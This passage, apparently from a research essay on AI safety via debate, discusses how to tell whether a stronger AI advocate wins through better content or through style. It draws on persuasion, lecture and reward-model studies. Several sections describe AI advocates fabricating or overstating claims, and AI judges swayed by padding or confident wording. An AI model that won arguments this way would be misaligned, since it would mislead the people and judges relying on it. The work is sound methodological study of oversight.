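A later control tests the wording more directly. Participants read that Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and that Linda is looking at Patrick, who isn't married. They were asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married. When 50 people who had given that answer read an argument for each side, 21 (42%) switched to the correct answer.

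Trouche and colleagues then showed people the same two arguments but changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person. The correct answer is now that we can't tell, so the argument for "yes" no longer works. Only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed their mind, so the argument's wording persuaded almost no one without its logic.

Wording may still make a valid argument more convincing. In another control, five randomly chosen explanations of the correct answer each changed the minds of between 33% and 63% of their readers. These differences could be due to chance, but only 83 people were split among the five explanations, so a 12.5-point effect from the writing could easily have gone unnoticed.

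The researchers also checked whether only unsure people had switched. In the main version of the Linda problem, 65 of the 166 people who gave the tempting answer changed their minds. In the more confident half, 42% of people switched, compared with 36% in the less confident half, which isn't a significant difference.

People can switch to a correct answer without understanding it, so two further experiments tested whether they could use the argument again. In one, 98 students worked on the Linda problem alone and then in small groups. Afterwards they worked on two new problems alone. One had the same logic as the original, but the correct answer to the other was that we can't tell, so a student who had only learned to answer "yes" would get it wrong.

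The share of correct answers rose from 22% to 63% after the discussion. All eleven groups that included someone with the correct answer adopted it, although in four of them that person wasn't the most confident member. Of the 55 students who had the correct answer after the discussion, 31 solved both new problems.

A similar test, in which judges try to solve new problems of the same kind, could help with the problem of clarity. If S's writing wins more verdicts but doesn't help judges solve the new problems, it may be making them feel they understand when they don't. The test works only for questions whose reasoning carries over to other questions, which rules out many disputes about motives or particular events.

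The last experiment, with ten-year-olds, includes an exception. For two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups in which a child had the correct answer adopted it. For a third problem, only 8 of 13 such groups did. In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. The profit is €20, but many children said €10, and confident children with the wrong answer often persuaded their groups.

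Trouche and colleagues suggest that children who had added up the sums correctly found it hard to explain what was wrong with the tempting answer. If so, the children had the right point but lacked the skill to present it, like W when it writes up S's list.

These results probably overstate how much content matters elsewhere. Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems where arguments were most likely to matter, because readers can check a correct solution themselves. A judge in a split appeal has no comparable way to check which argument is right.

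### What a list can lose or carry over

A list of points may lose the structure that made them convincing. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, gave people the Linda problem and then an argument written by an earlier participant. Complete arguments persuaded 50% of those who had started with the tempting answer. Incomplete ones, such as "Not matter Linda's marital status this would be true", persuaded 22%. If the lists give only the conclusions of S's points, those points may be much less convincing. The measured content effect will then be too small, especially if W's points were simpler and had less structure to lose.

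To check for such losses, the experimenter can also test the original cases against the fixed opponent. Suppose S's original case wins 83% of the time and the version S rebuilt from its own list wins 75%, while both of W's versions win 40%. S loses 8 points by working from its list and W loses none, so the lists need fuller entries. If S's two versions do equally well, the lists may still be incomplete, because S may have restored the missing steps. A third writer who rebuilds both cases from the lists alone is less likely to restore them.

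A list of arguments can also carry over the original wording. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that tries to tell whether a text's ideas came from a person or an AI, whoever wrote the words. The detector works from outlines of texts, but an outline can copy phrases from the original. An ordinary AI-writing detector labelled 8.5% of the outline text from human-written documents as human. This fell to 0.3% after an AI model paraphrased the outlines.

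S's phrasing could carry over into a list in the same way, and the experimenter would then credit its effect to S's points. Paraphrasing both lists reduces this risk. To check the result, the experimenter can ask readers who know both advocates' styles to guess from the wording which advocate each entry came from. Someone who has seen the original cases should also confirm that the paraphrase hasn't changed the points.

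### Repairs and garbled points

A strong writer may repair weak points while writing them up. In Claidière and colleagues' experiment, 26 people were persuaded by an incomplete argument and then wrote their own. Eighteen of them supplied the reasoning that the original had left out. If S does the same for W's points, the experimenter will mistake the effect of S's added content for the effect of S's writing.

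Writers may also add new material. Rajendhran and colleagues asked people to write fifty stories from outlines of AI-generated stories. Their detector attributed the ideas to AI in 96% of the original stories but 68% of the human versions. The human versions it missed generally followed their outlines but added new events or details about the setting.

An AI advocate that writes up a list of everyday examples might add expert opinion out of habit. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people who relied heavily on language models wrote essays with more statistics and expert opinion than people who wrote without a model.

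Someone who doesn't know which advocate wrote a version can detect such changes by comparing it with its list, point by point. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed a coding scheme in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* that could be adapted for this. They passed stories along chains of human or AI contributors and had an AI model label what each contributor did, such as originating, transforming, dropping, paraphrasing or elaborating story elements. In the all-human chains, 14% of the operations dropped story elements and 8% transformed them, while 44% of the operations in the all-AI chains were paraphrases.

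Li and colleagues asked for creativity, so advocates told to stick to a list of arguments will probably change them less. These advocates may paraphrase, but dropping, transforming or adding a point changes the content. Elaboration is harder to classify, because explaining how the evidence supports a claim may be clearer writing or new reasoning.

When a version fails the comparison, its writer should try again. Discarding failed versions instead would bias the results by leaving unusually complete lists, because writers are most likely to add something when a list has gaps.

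The opposite problem arises when W garbles S's points, which makes them look weaker than they are. Suppose W garbles one in five of the versions it writes from S's list. The faithful ones win 65% of the time and the garbled ones 40%, so the average is

0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60%,

the figure in the original example. If all of W's versions had been faithful and won 65%, the content effect would have been 25 points, the writing effect 10 and the interaction zero. Occasional garbling by W could therefore explain the whole interaction.

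To check whether W garbled S's points, the experimenter can ask people who have read only W's version to restate them, then compare their answers with S's list. If readers restate the points correctly but aren't persuaded, W's version was probably fair but dull. If they can't say how the invoice got into the stolen car, W has lost part of S's argument. The experimenter can also have a competent third writer write up both lists. If S's list beats W's by much more in the third writer's versions than in W's, W's writing probably hid some of the value of S's points.

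Faithful rewriting is possible, at least for short arguments. Claidière and colleagues also passed arguments about the Linda problem along four chains of people, each of whom read the previous person's argument and wrote a new one. After eight generations the arguments were about as persuasive as at the start, though the wording had often changed considerably. But the researchers passed on only complete arguments by people who had changed their minds, so we can't tell from the results how well a less capable writer would have done.

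### Points chosen because they persuade

Even with complete lists and faithful writers, the content effect measures how well S's points persuade, which may differ from how good they are. S may have picked a weak point that sounds authoritative over a stronger one that takes longer to explain. It may also have left out evidence for the other side. Swapping writers doesn't fix this, because W can't include evidence that isn't on S's list.

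Asking people to rate the lists would be quicker than running more trials, but ideas can seem better than they turn out to be. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned research ideas, some written by human experts and some by a language model. Reviewers had scored the model's ideas higher as proposals, but after the work was done, those scores fell more than the scores for the experts' ideas, and the lead disappeared. Arguments in a dispute might also seem weaker once someone examines the evidence behind them.

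One way to isolate selection is to pool all the points that S and W found. Each advocate then chooses five, and a third writer writes up both selections. If S's selection does no better than W's, S's earlier advantage probably came from finding points that W had missed. If S's selection still does better, S is choosing more persuasive points.

Questions with known answers can show whether those choices help the judge. Suppose S's points replace W's in an equal number of cases for true and false answers, against the same fixed opponent. The change in judge accuracy is then

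½ × (gain for true answers − gain for false answers).

If S's points add 30 percentage points to the win rate for true answers and 15 for false ones, the average content effect is 22.5 percentage points and judge accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points. If they add 22.5 percentage points on both sides, the content effect is the same but accuracy doesn't change. This calculation measures how useful S's points are to the judge, not how honestly S chose them.

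To look for misleading omissions, the experimenter can rerun the trials and give the judge the whole pool of evidence along with the written cases. This pool should include evidence that S and W found when preparing the other side. S's lead over W may shrink because the judge can now see either good points that W missed or evidence that S left out. Adding only the omitted evidence against S's answer would show how much S had gained from leaving it out.

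## Rewriting the same argument in a different style

Restyling means rewriting an argument in a different style while keeping its content fixed. The rewriter works from the full text, including the evidence and reasoning, so restyling preserves structure that can be lost when argument swapping reduces a case to a list of points. An experimenter can give every argument the same neutral style or deliberately vary the style of each one.

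### Removing style and varying it

In the swapping example, S wins 75% of the time against a fixed opponent with its own cases, and W wins 40% of the time with its own. Suppose a language model rewrites all the cases, including the opponent's, in the same plain prose, and S's win rate falls to 65% while W's rises to 45%. S's lead then shrinks from 35 percentage points to 20.

The 20 points of S's lead that remain after the rewriting can't come from any difference in style that the rewriting removed. They probably come from S's arguments, or from the order S put them in if the rewriter kept it. The 15 points that disappeared look like the effect of S's style, but they also include the effect of any good evidence that the rewriter dropped from S's cases. If S's whole lead had disappeared, we couldn't tell from the win rates whether S had been winning on style or the rewriter had blurred the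 differences in content.

Neutral prose is also a style, and the stronger advocate's points may do better in some styles than in others, so it's worth repeating the test with a second style. If the first rewrite read like a police report, the second could read like a textbook.

In the other kind of test, the experimenter produces a cautious and a confident version of each argument and compares how often they win. This measures how sensitive the judge is to confidence. It doesn't yet explain S's lead, because W may sound just as confident. Suppose confidence adds 12 percentage points to an argument's win rate, and 80% of S's arguments are confident compared with 30% of W's. Confidence then accounts for about

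12 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 6 percentage points

of S's lead, provided that it helps both advocates' arguments equally.

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasive wording can raise the scores AI judges give to incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found related biases in human debate judges. Changes in how one side argued moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Neither study measured how much a particular advocate relies on style. To measure that, the experimenter has to rewrite the advocate's own arguments in a different style.

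### Rewriting twice

Rewriters tend to change more than the experimenter asked for. These unintended changes, in content or in another feature, are called off-target changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to stop them from distorting the result. The method was designed for reward models, which score texts as a stand-in for human preferences, but it also works with a judge's verdicts.

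One of their tests measured whether starting a film review with a vowel changes a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, such as one beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". The reward model gave this review −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

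To state this generally, let R(y) be the score of text y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of y with and without the feature of interest. If the original text has the feature, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

If the original lacks the feature, the estimate is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

RATE averages these differences over all the texts. It doesn't use the original texts' scores, so every text it compares has been rewritten at least once.

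Here is a made-up example with confident arguments by S:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original, confident | 70% |
| Rewritten to sound cautious | 62% |
| Rewritten again to sound confident | 74% |

The original's win rate is 8 percentage points higher than the cautious rewrite's, but the confident rewrite's is 12 points higher. The extra 4 points are the difference between the original and the confident rewrite. If rewriting tidies every text and that tidying adds 4 points, the cautious rewrite would have won only 58% of the time without it, and 12 points is the right estimate of the effect of confident style.

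Comparing the original with the second rewrite is also a useful check. If the rewriter changed only the confidence, the two versions should do equally well. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of a collection of AI responses and then changed it back, the scores didn't return to their original values.

The average effect of a feature such as a confident tone can differ between texts that originally had it and texts that didn't. Averaging over the stronger advocate's confident arguments estimates how much that advocate gains from its confidence. Averaging over the weaker advocate's cautious arguments estimates how much the weaker advocate would gain by imitating the stronger one. An experimenter should report the two averages separately, because a confident tone may help more when an argument already has good evidence.

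Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to several leading reward models and estimated a much smaller preference for length than they got by simply comparing the scores of long and short texts. They conclude that the reported length bias of reward models may come mainly from comparing texts that also differ in other ways.

### When the errors don't cancel

RATE's main assumption is that off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o corrects typos both when it adds the feature and when it removes it, the corrections don't bias the estimate. But if it invents a supporting detail only when making an argument confident, the detail appears in just one of the two versions, and RATE counts its effect as part of the effect of confidence.

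Reber and colleagues also assume that off-target changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the feature. Win rates can't always satisfy this, since tidying can't add 4 percentage points to the win rate of an argument that already wins 98% of the time. Converting win rates to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, removes this ceiling, but the assumption still fails if the judge minds typos more in a confident argument than in a cautious one.

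Even when the errors cancel, rewriting can change the content. Another review in the same experiment began "My girlfriend once brought around The Zombie Chronicles". GPT-4o's first rewrite changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and its second changed that to "My ex-girlfriend". The original and the two rewrites scored −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1, so the factual change hardly affected the estimate. If a rewriter loses a piece of evidence in the same way, both rewrites will lack it, and RATE will measure the effect of style on a weaker argument than the one S wrote.

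Telling a model to preserve an argument's stance while changing its style doesn't guarantee that it will. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports an audit in which a model rewrote 15,705 pieces of forum-style advice under instructions to change the register but preserve the verdict, stance and depth. Only 36.5% of the rewrites kept the original's persona. For example, 38% of Stoic responses became "Healer" responses. The median length more than doubled, from 51 words to 116. This was a severe test, because the originals were blunt and the model doesn't usually write that way.

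Testing both the addition and the removal of a feature catches some failures that one test alone would miss. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose features that a reward model might favour. They added each feature to a low-scoring response and removed it from a high-scoring one. For one combination of models, adding the feature raised the score in 65% of cases, removing it lowered the score in 59%, and both happened in 48%. About a quarter of the features that passed the first test failed the second. The feature may not have mattered in the second text, or the rewriter may have changed something else that hid its effect.

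AI judges may also change their verdicts in response to any rewording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model they tested changed its answer 14.9% of the time. A harmless paraphrase of a single sentence changed the answer almost as often (14.1%), so the first figure is not good evidence of gender bias. The researchers then reexamined an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and to the style of the text. After they allowed for the effect of paraphrasing, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. The same approach did detect gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so it isn't too strict to detect real effects.

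A restyling experiment should include a version that paraphrases each argument in its original style and changes about as many words as the restyled version does. If restyling changes 15% of verdicts and paraphrasing changes 14%, the new style itself has little effect on verdicts.

The direction of the changes matters too. If 15 of 100 verdicts change, S gains only 1 percentage point when 8 changes are in its favour and 7 are against, but 13 points when 14 are in its favour and 1 is against. Yang and colleagues also recommend recording the judge's probabilities, because a drop from 95% to 85% shows that the edit had an effect even though the verdict is unchanged.

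An experiment can tolerate some unintended changes in its rewrites. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to identify how AI judges respond to irrelevant features, distinguishes accidental changes to the content from unintended changes to other features. Its error bound grows as either kind of change gets larger relative to the intended one. This favours strong contrasts in style over subtle ones, because an accidental effect of 2 percentage points matters less beside an intended effect of 20 than beside one of 3. But an extreme style may force the rewriter to alter more of the content, so the experimenter still has to check the rewrites.

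### Hedges that carry information

Rewriting twice doesn't help when changing the feature also changes what the argument claims. "Pashkov probably left the invoice to frame the Cubans" and "Pashkov left the invoice to frame the Cubans" mention the same facts, but the second makes a stronger claim. If the evidence supports only "probably", removing the word misinforms the judge.

Researchers differ on whether changing the strength of a claim is a change of style or of substance. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) includes requests for a more cautious tone among its everyday stylistic rewrites, along with correcting the grammar and improving the flow. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) treats the strength of a claim as substance. It has a model rewrite scientific sentences to claim more than the evidence supports, while keeping the facts and register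 the same and the length nearly the same. The second approach is better suited to studying advocates because it changes little besides the strength of a claim.

An experimenter can mark the hedges that qualify a particular claim, such as "probably" and "in most cases", and tell the rewriter to leave them alone. The rewriter can still change expressions that only project confidence, such as "I have no doubt". A separate experiment can vary the marked hedges. If the stronger advocate wins mainly because it drops hedges that its evidence requires, it is winning by overstating its case. If the weaker advocate loses because it says "possibly" about something the story makes certain, it is also misreporting the evidence, by understating its case.

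### Lectures with the same content

A change of style can also help the judge understand the argument. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, note that making an answer clearer tends to change its length too. To tell whether a new style improved the judge's understanding or only made the argument more appealing, an experimenter has to measure both understanding and appeal, as researchers who study lectures have done for decades.

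In the best-known case, described by Ware and Williams (1974) in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, an actor introduced as Dr Fox gave an entertaining lecture full of double talk and contradictions. The audience rated it favourably, and the researchers concluded in 1973 that the listeners had an illusion of having learned, but they hadn't tested the listeners or asked them how much they had learned. *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, which replicated the study to look for another explanation, rules out "educational seduction".

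Ware and Williams therefore ran a better experiment. The same actor recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, which covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points in either a lively or a flat manner. Filler replaced the missing points. The researchers randomly divided three classes into groups, and 207 students each watched one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test:

| | 26 points | 14 points | 4 points |
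|---|---|---|---|
| Test score, lively | 12.5 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| Test score, flat | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| Rating, lively | 58.0 | 59.1 | 53.9 |
| Rating, flat | 48.7 | 35.5 | 34.4 |

Students who watched a lively lecture answered about 2.4 more questions correctly, on average, than those who watched a flat one that covered the same number of points. Raising the number of points from 4 to 26 added 3.0 correct answers when the lecture was lively and 1.1 when it was flat. The lively lecture with 4 points and the flat one with 26 produced the same average score. An experimenter who counted all of the delivery as empty rhetoric would therefore have missed a benefit to the students.

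When the delivery was lively, the number of points the speaker made had no significant effect on the ratings. Someone who had only the ratings would have concluded that content hardly matters when the speaker is entertaining, but the students' test scores suggest otherwise.

Ware and Williams don't know whether the lively lectures taught the students more or just made them try harder on the test. Much of each score probably came from guessing or earlier knowledge, since students who had heard only 4 points still answered 8 or 9 questions correctly. The lectures also used six separate scripts, so the lively and flat versions may have differed in wording as well as in manner.

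The students' incentives also seem to matter. Marsh and Ware (1981) reanalysed data from two experiments of this kind in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*. Among the students whose incentives were most like those in a real class, they found no support for the idea that a lecturer's expressiveness has an overriding influence on ratings. An experiment may therefore exaggerate the influence of style if its judges have no reason to get the answer right.

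Later experiments kept the words fixed. In *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues showed students one of two versions of a 22-minute animated lecture, with the same slides and script. The instructor spoke smoothly and confidently in one version, and stumbled, paused and said "um" a lot in the other.

In the first experiment, which analysed 70 students, those who heard the fluent version rated the instructor as much more effective, by about 1.3 standard deviations. They scored 66% on the test, and those who heard the halting version scored 65%. Both groups had predicted 62%. The fluent delivery improved students' opinion of the instructor but didn't measurably change how much they learned or thought they had learned. With groups this small, the margin of error on the test scores is about 9 percentage points, so the experiment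 could have missed a modest benefit.

Fluency has made students overconfident in other experiments. Carpenter and colleagues describe an earlier one that used a video of about a minute. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember about twice as much as they did, while those who saw the halting version predicted their scores fairly accurately. The two groups learned about the same amount. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues state their result in the title of their paper, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. An experiment described in the Psychonomic Society's *Avoiding illusions of learning* also compared students' notes, and those who heard the fluent lecture didn't take more or better notes.

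But the evidence is mixed. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, report that fluency can affect both how much students think they learned and how much they did learn. A halting speaker may sometimes be so hard to follow that listeners miss the content, and then fluency would help them learn as well as making the speaker seem better.

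An experimenter can apply the same two measures to judges by asking each one questions about the argument after the verdict. If S's style raises both the win rate and the share of correct answers, part of its advantage probably comes from clarity. The questions should also cover the opponent's argument, because otherwise a style that makes judges forget the other side would look like good explanation.

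### Persuasive explanations from an AI

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive writing affects people who, unlike lecture audiences, have to choose between answers. Their 320 participants read short descriptions of people and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. For each description, they saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each participant made 20 decisions in one of these four conditions, and each condition had 40 participants per task.

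Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. This effect was weaker for somewhat persuasive explanations and weaker still for extremely persuasive ones. Having any explanation seems to have mattered more than how persuasive it was.

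An exploratory analysis suggests why following the AI more often didn't make people more accurate. Explanations increased agreement with the AI's wrong predictions at least as much as with its correct ones. Participants were better at telling which predictions to trust when they saw no explanation. The share who outperformed the AI was 30% with the prediction alone and 31% with a neutral explanation, but 23% and 24% with the two persuasive kinds. Each condition had only 80 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

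The explanations were similar in length and reading level, and the researchers used only cases where GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three prompts. But GPT-4o wrote each explanation from scratch, so the reasons could change along with the style. Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme version contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. To isolate style, an experimenter could have a model rewrite the neutral explanation to be more persuasive, then check that the rewrite keeps every reason.

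### Neutral prose that nobody would write

A neutral style can be so flat that judges stop reading carefully. Suppose this makes them guess in 43% of trials. S's win rate would fall from 75% to about 64%, and W's would rise from 40% to about 44%. This is almost the same pattern as in the first example. The experimenter would conclude that 15 percentage points of S's lead came from style, even if none of it did.

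One precaution is to add pairs of arguments that differ in a known way, such as the case for the scapegoat with and without the sentence about the invoice. If judges notice the difference in the original prose but not in the neutral prose, the neutral style has obscured it. Asking other readers which texts seem unnatural also helps and takes less work.

Some AI judges in the tournaments sided most often with advocates from their own model family, so a judge may also favour any text that a related model has rewritten. Comparing an original with a single rewrite would then not separate this preference from the effect of style. RATE avoids most of this problem because the same model rewrites both of the texts it compares. In the neutral-style test, the opponent's texts need rewriting too, or the judge may favour S and W over the opponent for the same reason.

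If S and the rewriter are related, the rewriter may leave S's prose almost untouched while changing W's a great deal. Counting the words it changes for each advocate would reveal this imbalance, and repeating the experiment with a rewriter from another family would show whether the imbalance affects the result.

Another check could adapt a method Srivastava and colleagues use to train reward models. They take a pair of answers, match it with an unrelated question, and label the answers a tie because neither is useful there. An experimenter could likewise show a judge the original and rewritten arguments as answers to a different dispute. If the judge still prefers the rewritten one, it must be responding to something other than how well the argument supports its answer.

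### Checking that the content stayed the same

The rewriting model shouldn't be the only one to check its own work. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) used a second instance of the rewriting model to look for invented figures and false statements in the rewritten transcripts, and discarded every version that failed. A second instance can catch careless errors, but it probably misses the same kinds of errors as the first. As in argument swapping, having the model redo the failed rewrites would bias the results less than discarding them.

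*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of AI judges that locate the step where something went wrong, also had people check its paraphrases. They compared 60 paraphrased texts with the originals and rated 56 as equivalent, 4 as slightly different and none as materially different. GPT-4.1 rated 569 of all 570 pairs as equivalent, but the study doesn't count this as an independent check because GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges in the experiment. Paraphrasing still changed roughly one in seven of the judges' answers, about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

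Finding no material differences in 60 pairs is reassuring, but a sample that size could miss them even if up to about 5% of all the pairs had one. The texts were also only about 40 to 55 words long, and a rewriter has many more chances to drop something from a full argument.

To run this check on arguments, the experimenter could recruit readers who won't act as judges and hide from them who wrote each argument, which version is the original, what style the rewriter was aiming for, and whether the argument won.

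1. Each reader sees one version and lists its claims, the evidence for each claim and how certain the writer is. Someone else, also blind, compares the lists for the two versions.
2. Other readers see both versions side by side in random order and rate them as equivalent, slightly different or materially different, and note what changed.
3. Among the real pairs, the experimenter hides some with a deliberate change, such as a missing quotation or a "may have" that has become "did".

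Reading one version at a time shows whether the point still gets across, while comparing the versions side by side is better at catching small changes. The planted changes measure how many changes the readers miss. If readers catch 16 of 20 and find nothing wrong in 60 real pairs, the upper limit on the share of pairs with material changes rises from about 5% to about 6%. If they catch 5 of the 20, it rises to about 20%, and the experimenter needs more careful readers.

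The experimenter should also compare the rewriter's failure rates for S and W. Suppose the rewriter drops important evidence from 10% of S's cases and 2% of W's, perhaps because S's arguments are more intricate. The neutral-style test would then understate the strength of S's content and overstate the effect of S's style, even if the overall failure rate of 6% seems tolerable.

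## Checking what the winning side claims

Even when argument swapping and restyling show that S isn't winning on style alone, S doesn't necessarily have the better case. It may offer more facts than W, invent some of them, or choose true ones that mislead. All of these count as content under both methods, so the experimenter also has to check what S says.

### An audit of claims

An audit compares an advocate's claims with a fixed record, meaning all the evidence that the advocates could draw on. In the Pashkov dispute the record is the story, and in a legal dispute it might be a numbered list of exhibits and testimony. The experimenter has to settle the record before the trials, because otherwise nobody can say whether a new fact is a discovery or an invention. The audit then has four steps:

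1. Split each argument into claims by a written rule, counting a repeated claim once.
2. Compare each factual claim with the record and mark it as accurate, distorted or absent. Mark conclusions separately as inferences, and note whether they follow from the evidence.
3. Mark whether each claim bears on the question, which it does if it is more likely to be true under one answer than under the other.
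4. List the important evidence against the advocate's answer that the advocate left out.

Here is how the audit might treat five claims from a made-up case for W's answer:

| Claim | Compared with the story | Bearing on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Pashkov said, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States" | Accurate | Supports W's answer |
| Pashkov told the Cubans to attack the Americans | Distorted | Would support W's answer if true |
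| The Cubans showed Pashkov a map of American bases | Absent | Would support W's answer if true |
| Pashkov is a Russian spy | Accurate | None, because it fits both answers |
| Pashkov put the Cubans' invoice in his pocket | Accurate, but W omits that he later leaves it in a stolen car | Supports S's answer once the judge knows the rest |

The audit doesn't show which claims won the trial, so the experimenter has to remove claims and run the trials again. Suppose S wins 75% of its trials with two fabricated claims in each case. Its win rate falls to 66% without the fabrications, but only to 71% without two randomly chosen accurate claims. The fabrications then raised the win rate by 9 percentage points, 5 more than the accurate claims did. Without the second comparison, we couldn't tell whether S won less often because the fabrications were especially persuasive or because its case had become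 shorter.

### More claims and less accuracy

Two large experiments on political opinions have measured claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a message or conversation. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk to language models that argued for assigned positions. The issues had no agreed answers, so the researchers measured changes of opinion rather than judge accuracy. They used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 claims and a version of it with web search to rate their accuracy.

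Each model received one of eight prompts at random. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, moved opinions by less than 8.3 points. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

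The claims were often wrong, however. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, and 62% of them were accurate. With the other prompts it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. People who talked to the model under the information prompt therefore heard roughly twice as many accurate claims as the others, but at least four times as many inaccurate ones.

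The inaccurate claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. At ten claims per conversation, that is one extra inaccurate claim every four conversations, so this was a weak test of whether fabrication makes a model more persuasive.

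Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, we can be confident that the information prompt made the models more persuasive. They estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between their conditions, or 75% for models trained by major developers. But they didn't assign claim density, and a prompt that increases it may also change other things, such as the tone or the choice of topics, so part of this association could come from those changes.

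Another result from the study suggests that it did. The researchers had some open models write at least a dozen drafts of each reply, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points, so the chosen drafts were probably more persuasive in other ways too.

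### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment limited how much the AI could write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters could prepare in advance and earn bonuses for persuading people, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, it led by 4.1 points.

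The researchers then added an AI that wrote about as much as a debater, and as slowly. Its replies averaged 55 words and arrived after 92 seconds, while the ordinary AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. (The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7.)

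People were randomly assigned to a version of the AI, so this is good evidence that the AI led because it could write more in less time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of claims, because shorter replies also leave less room for explanation and people had a minute and a half to think between messages. People rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it, but only about 6 points lower on enjoyment. That fits the explanation that the AI persuaded people through information, but people may also say they learned more from whoever persuaded them.

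To estimate how much of the AI's lead claims could account for, the researchers used statistical adjustment. They fitted a model of roughly this form:

final opinion = a + b × log(number of claims) + c × (1 for AI, 0 for a human) + other terms.

If c is close to zero, AI and human advocates who make the same number of claims are about equally persuasive. The estimate of c was 0.9 points in one direction without the slower AI and 1.4 points in the other with it, neither statistically significant. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that claim density may explain much of the AI's advantage.

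This is weaker evidence than the result of slowing the AI down. People could end the conversation after two turns, and someone who was starting to be persuaded may have stayed longer and asked for more evidence. Persuasion would then partly explain the number of claims. Adjustment also can't remove the effect of differences between advocates that the researchers didn't measure.

The debaters' own figures suggest that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so the coached debaters made between 4 and 5. The slower AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than they were. If only the number of claims mattered, it should have led them by roughly two points, judging by the gap between the uncoached debaters and the unrestricted AI.

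To test claim density directly, an experimenter could prepare four versions of each case, with 4 or 12 claims and 150 or 450 words, and assign them at random. Comparing versions with the same claims would show the effect of adding words, and comparing versions of the same length would show the effect of adding claims, though each claim would then get less explanation.

### Words without content

Extra words can sway AI judges even when they mean nothing. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, took multiple-choice questions that AI models had answered correctly and had another model argue for a wrong answer. In some versions the argument came with the reasoning that the model had written before it. In others the researchers replaced this reasoning with something else:

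| Text added to the argument | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The model's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Padding symbols | 62.3% |
| Random words and word fragments | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the question | 32.4% |

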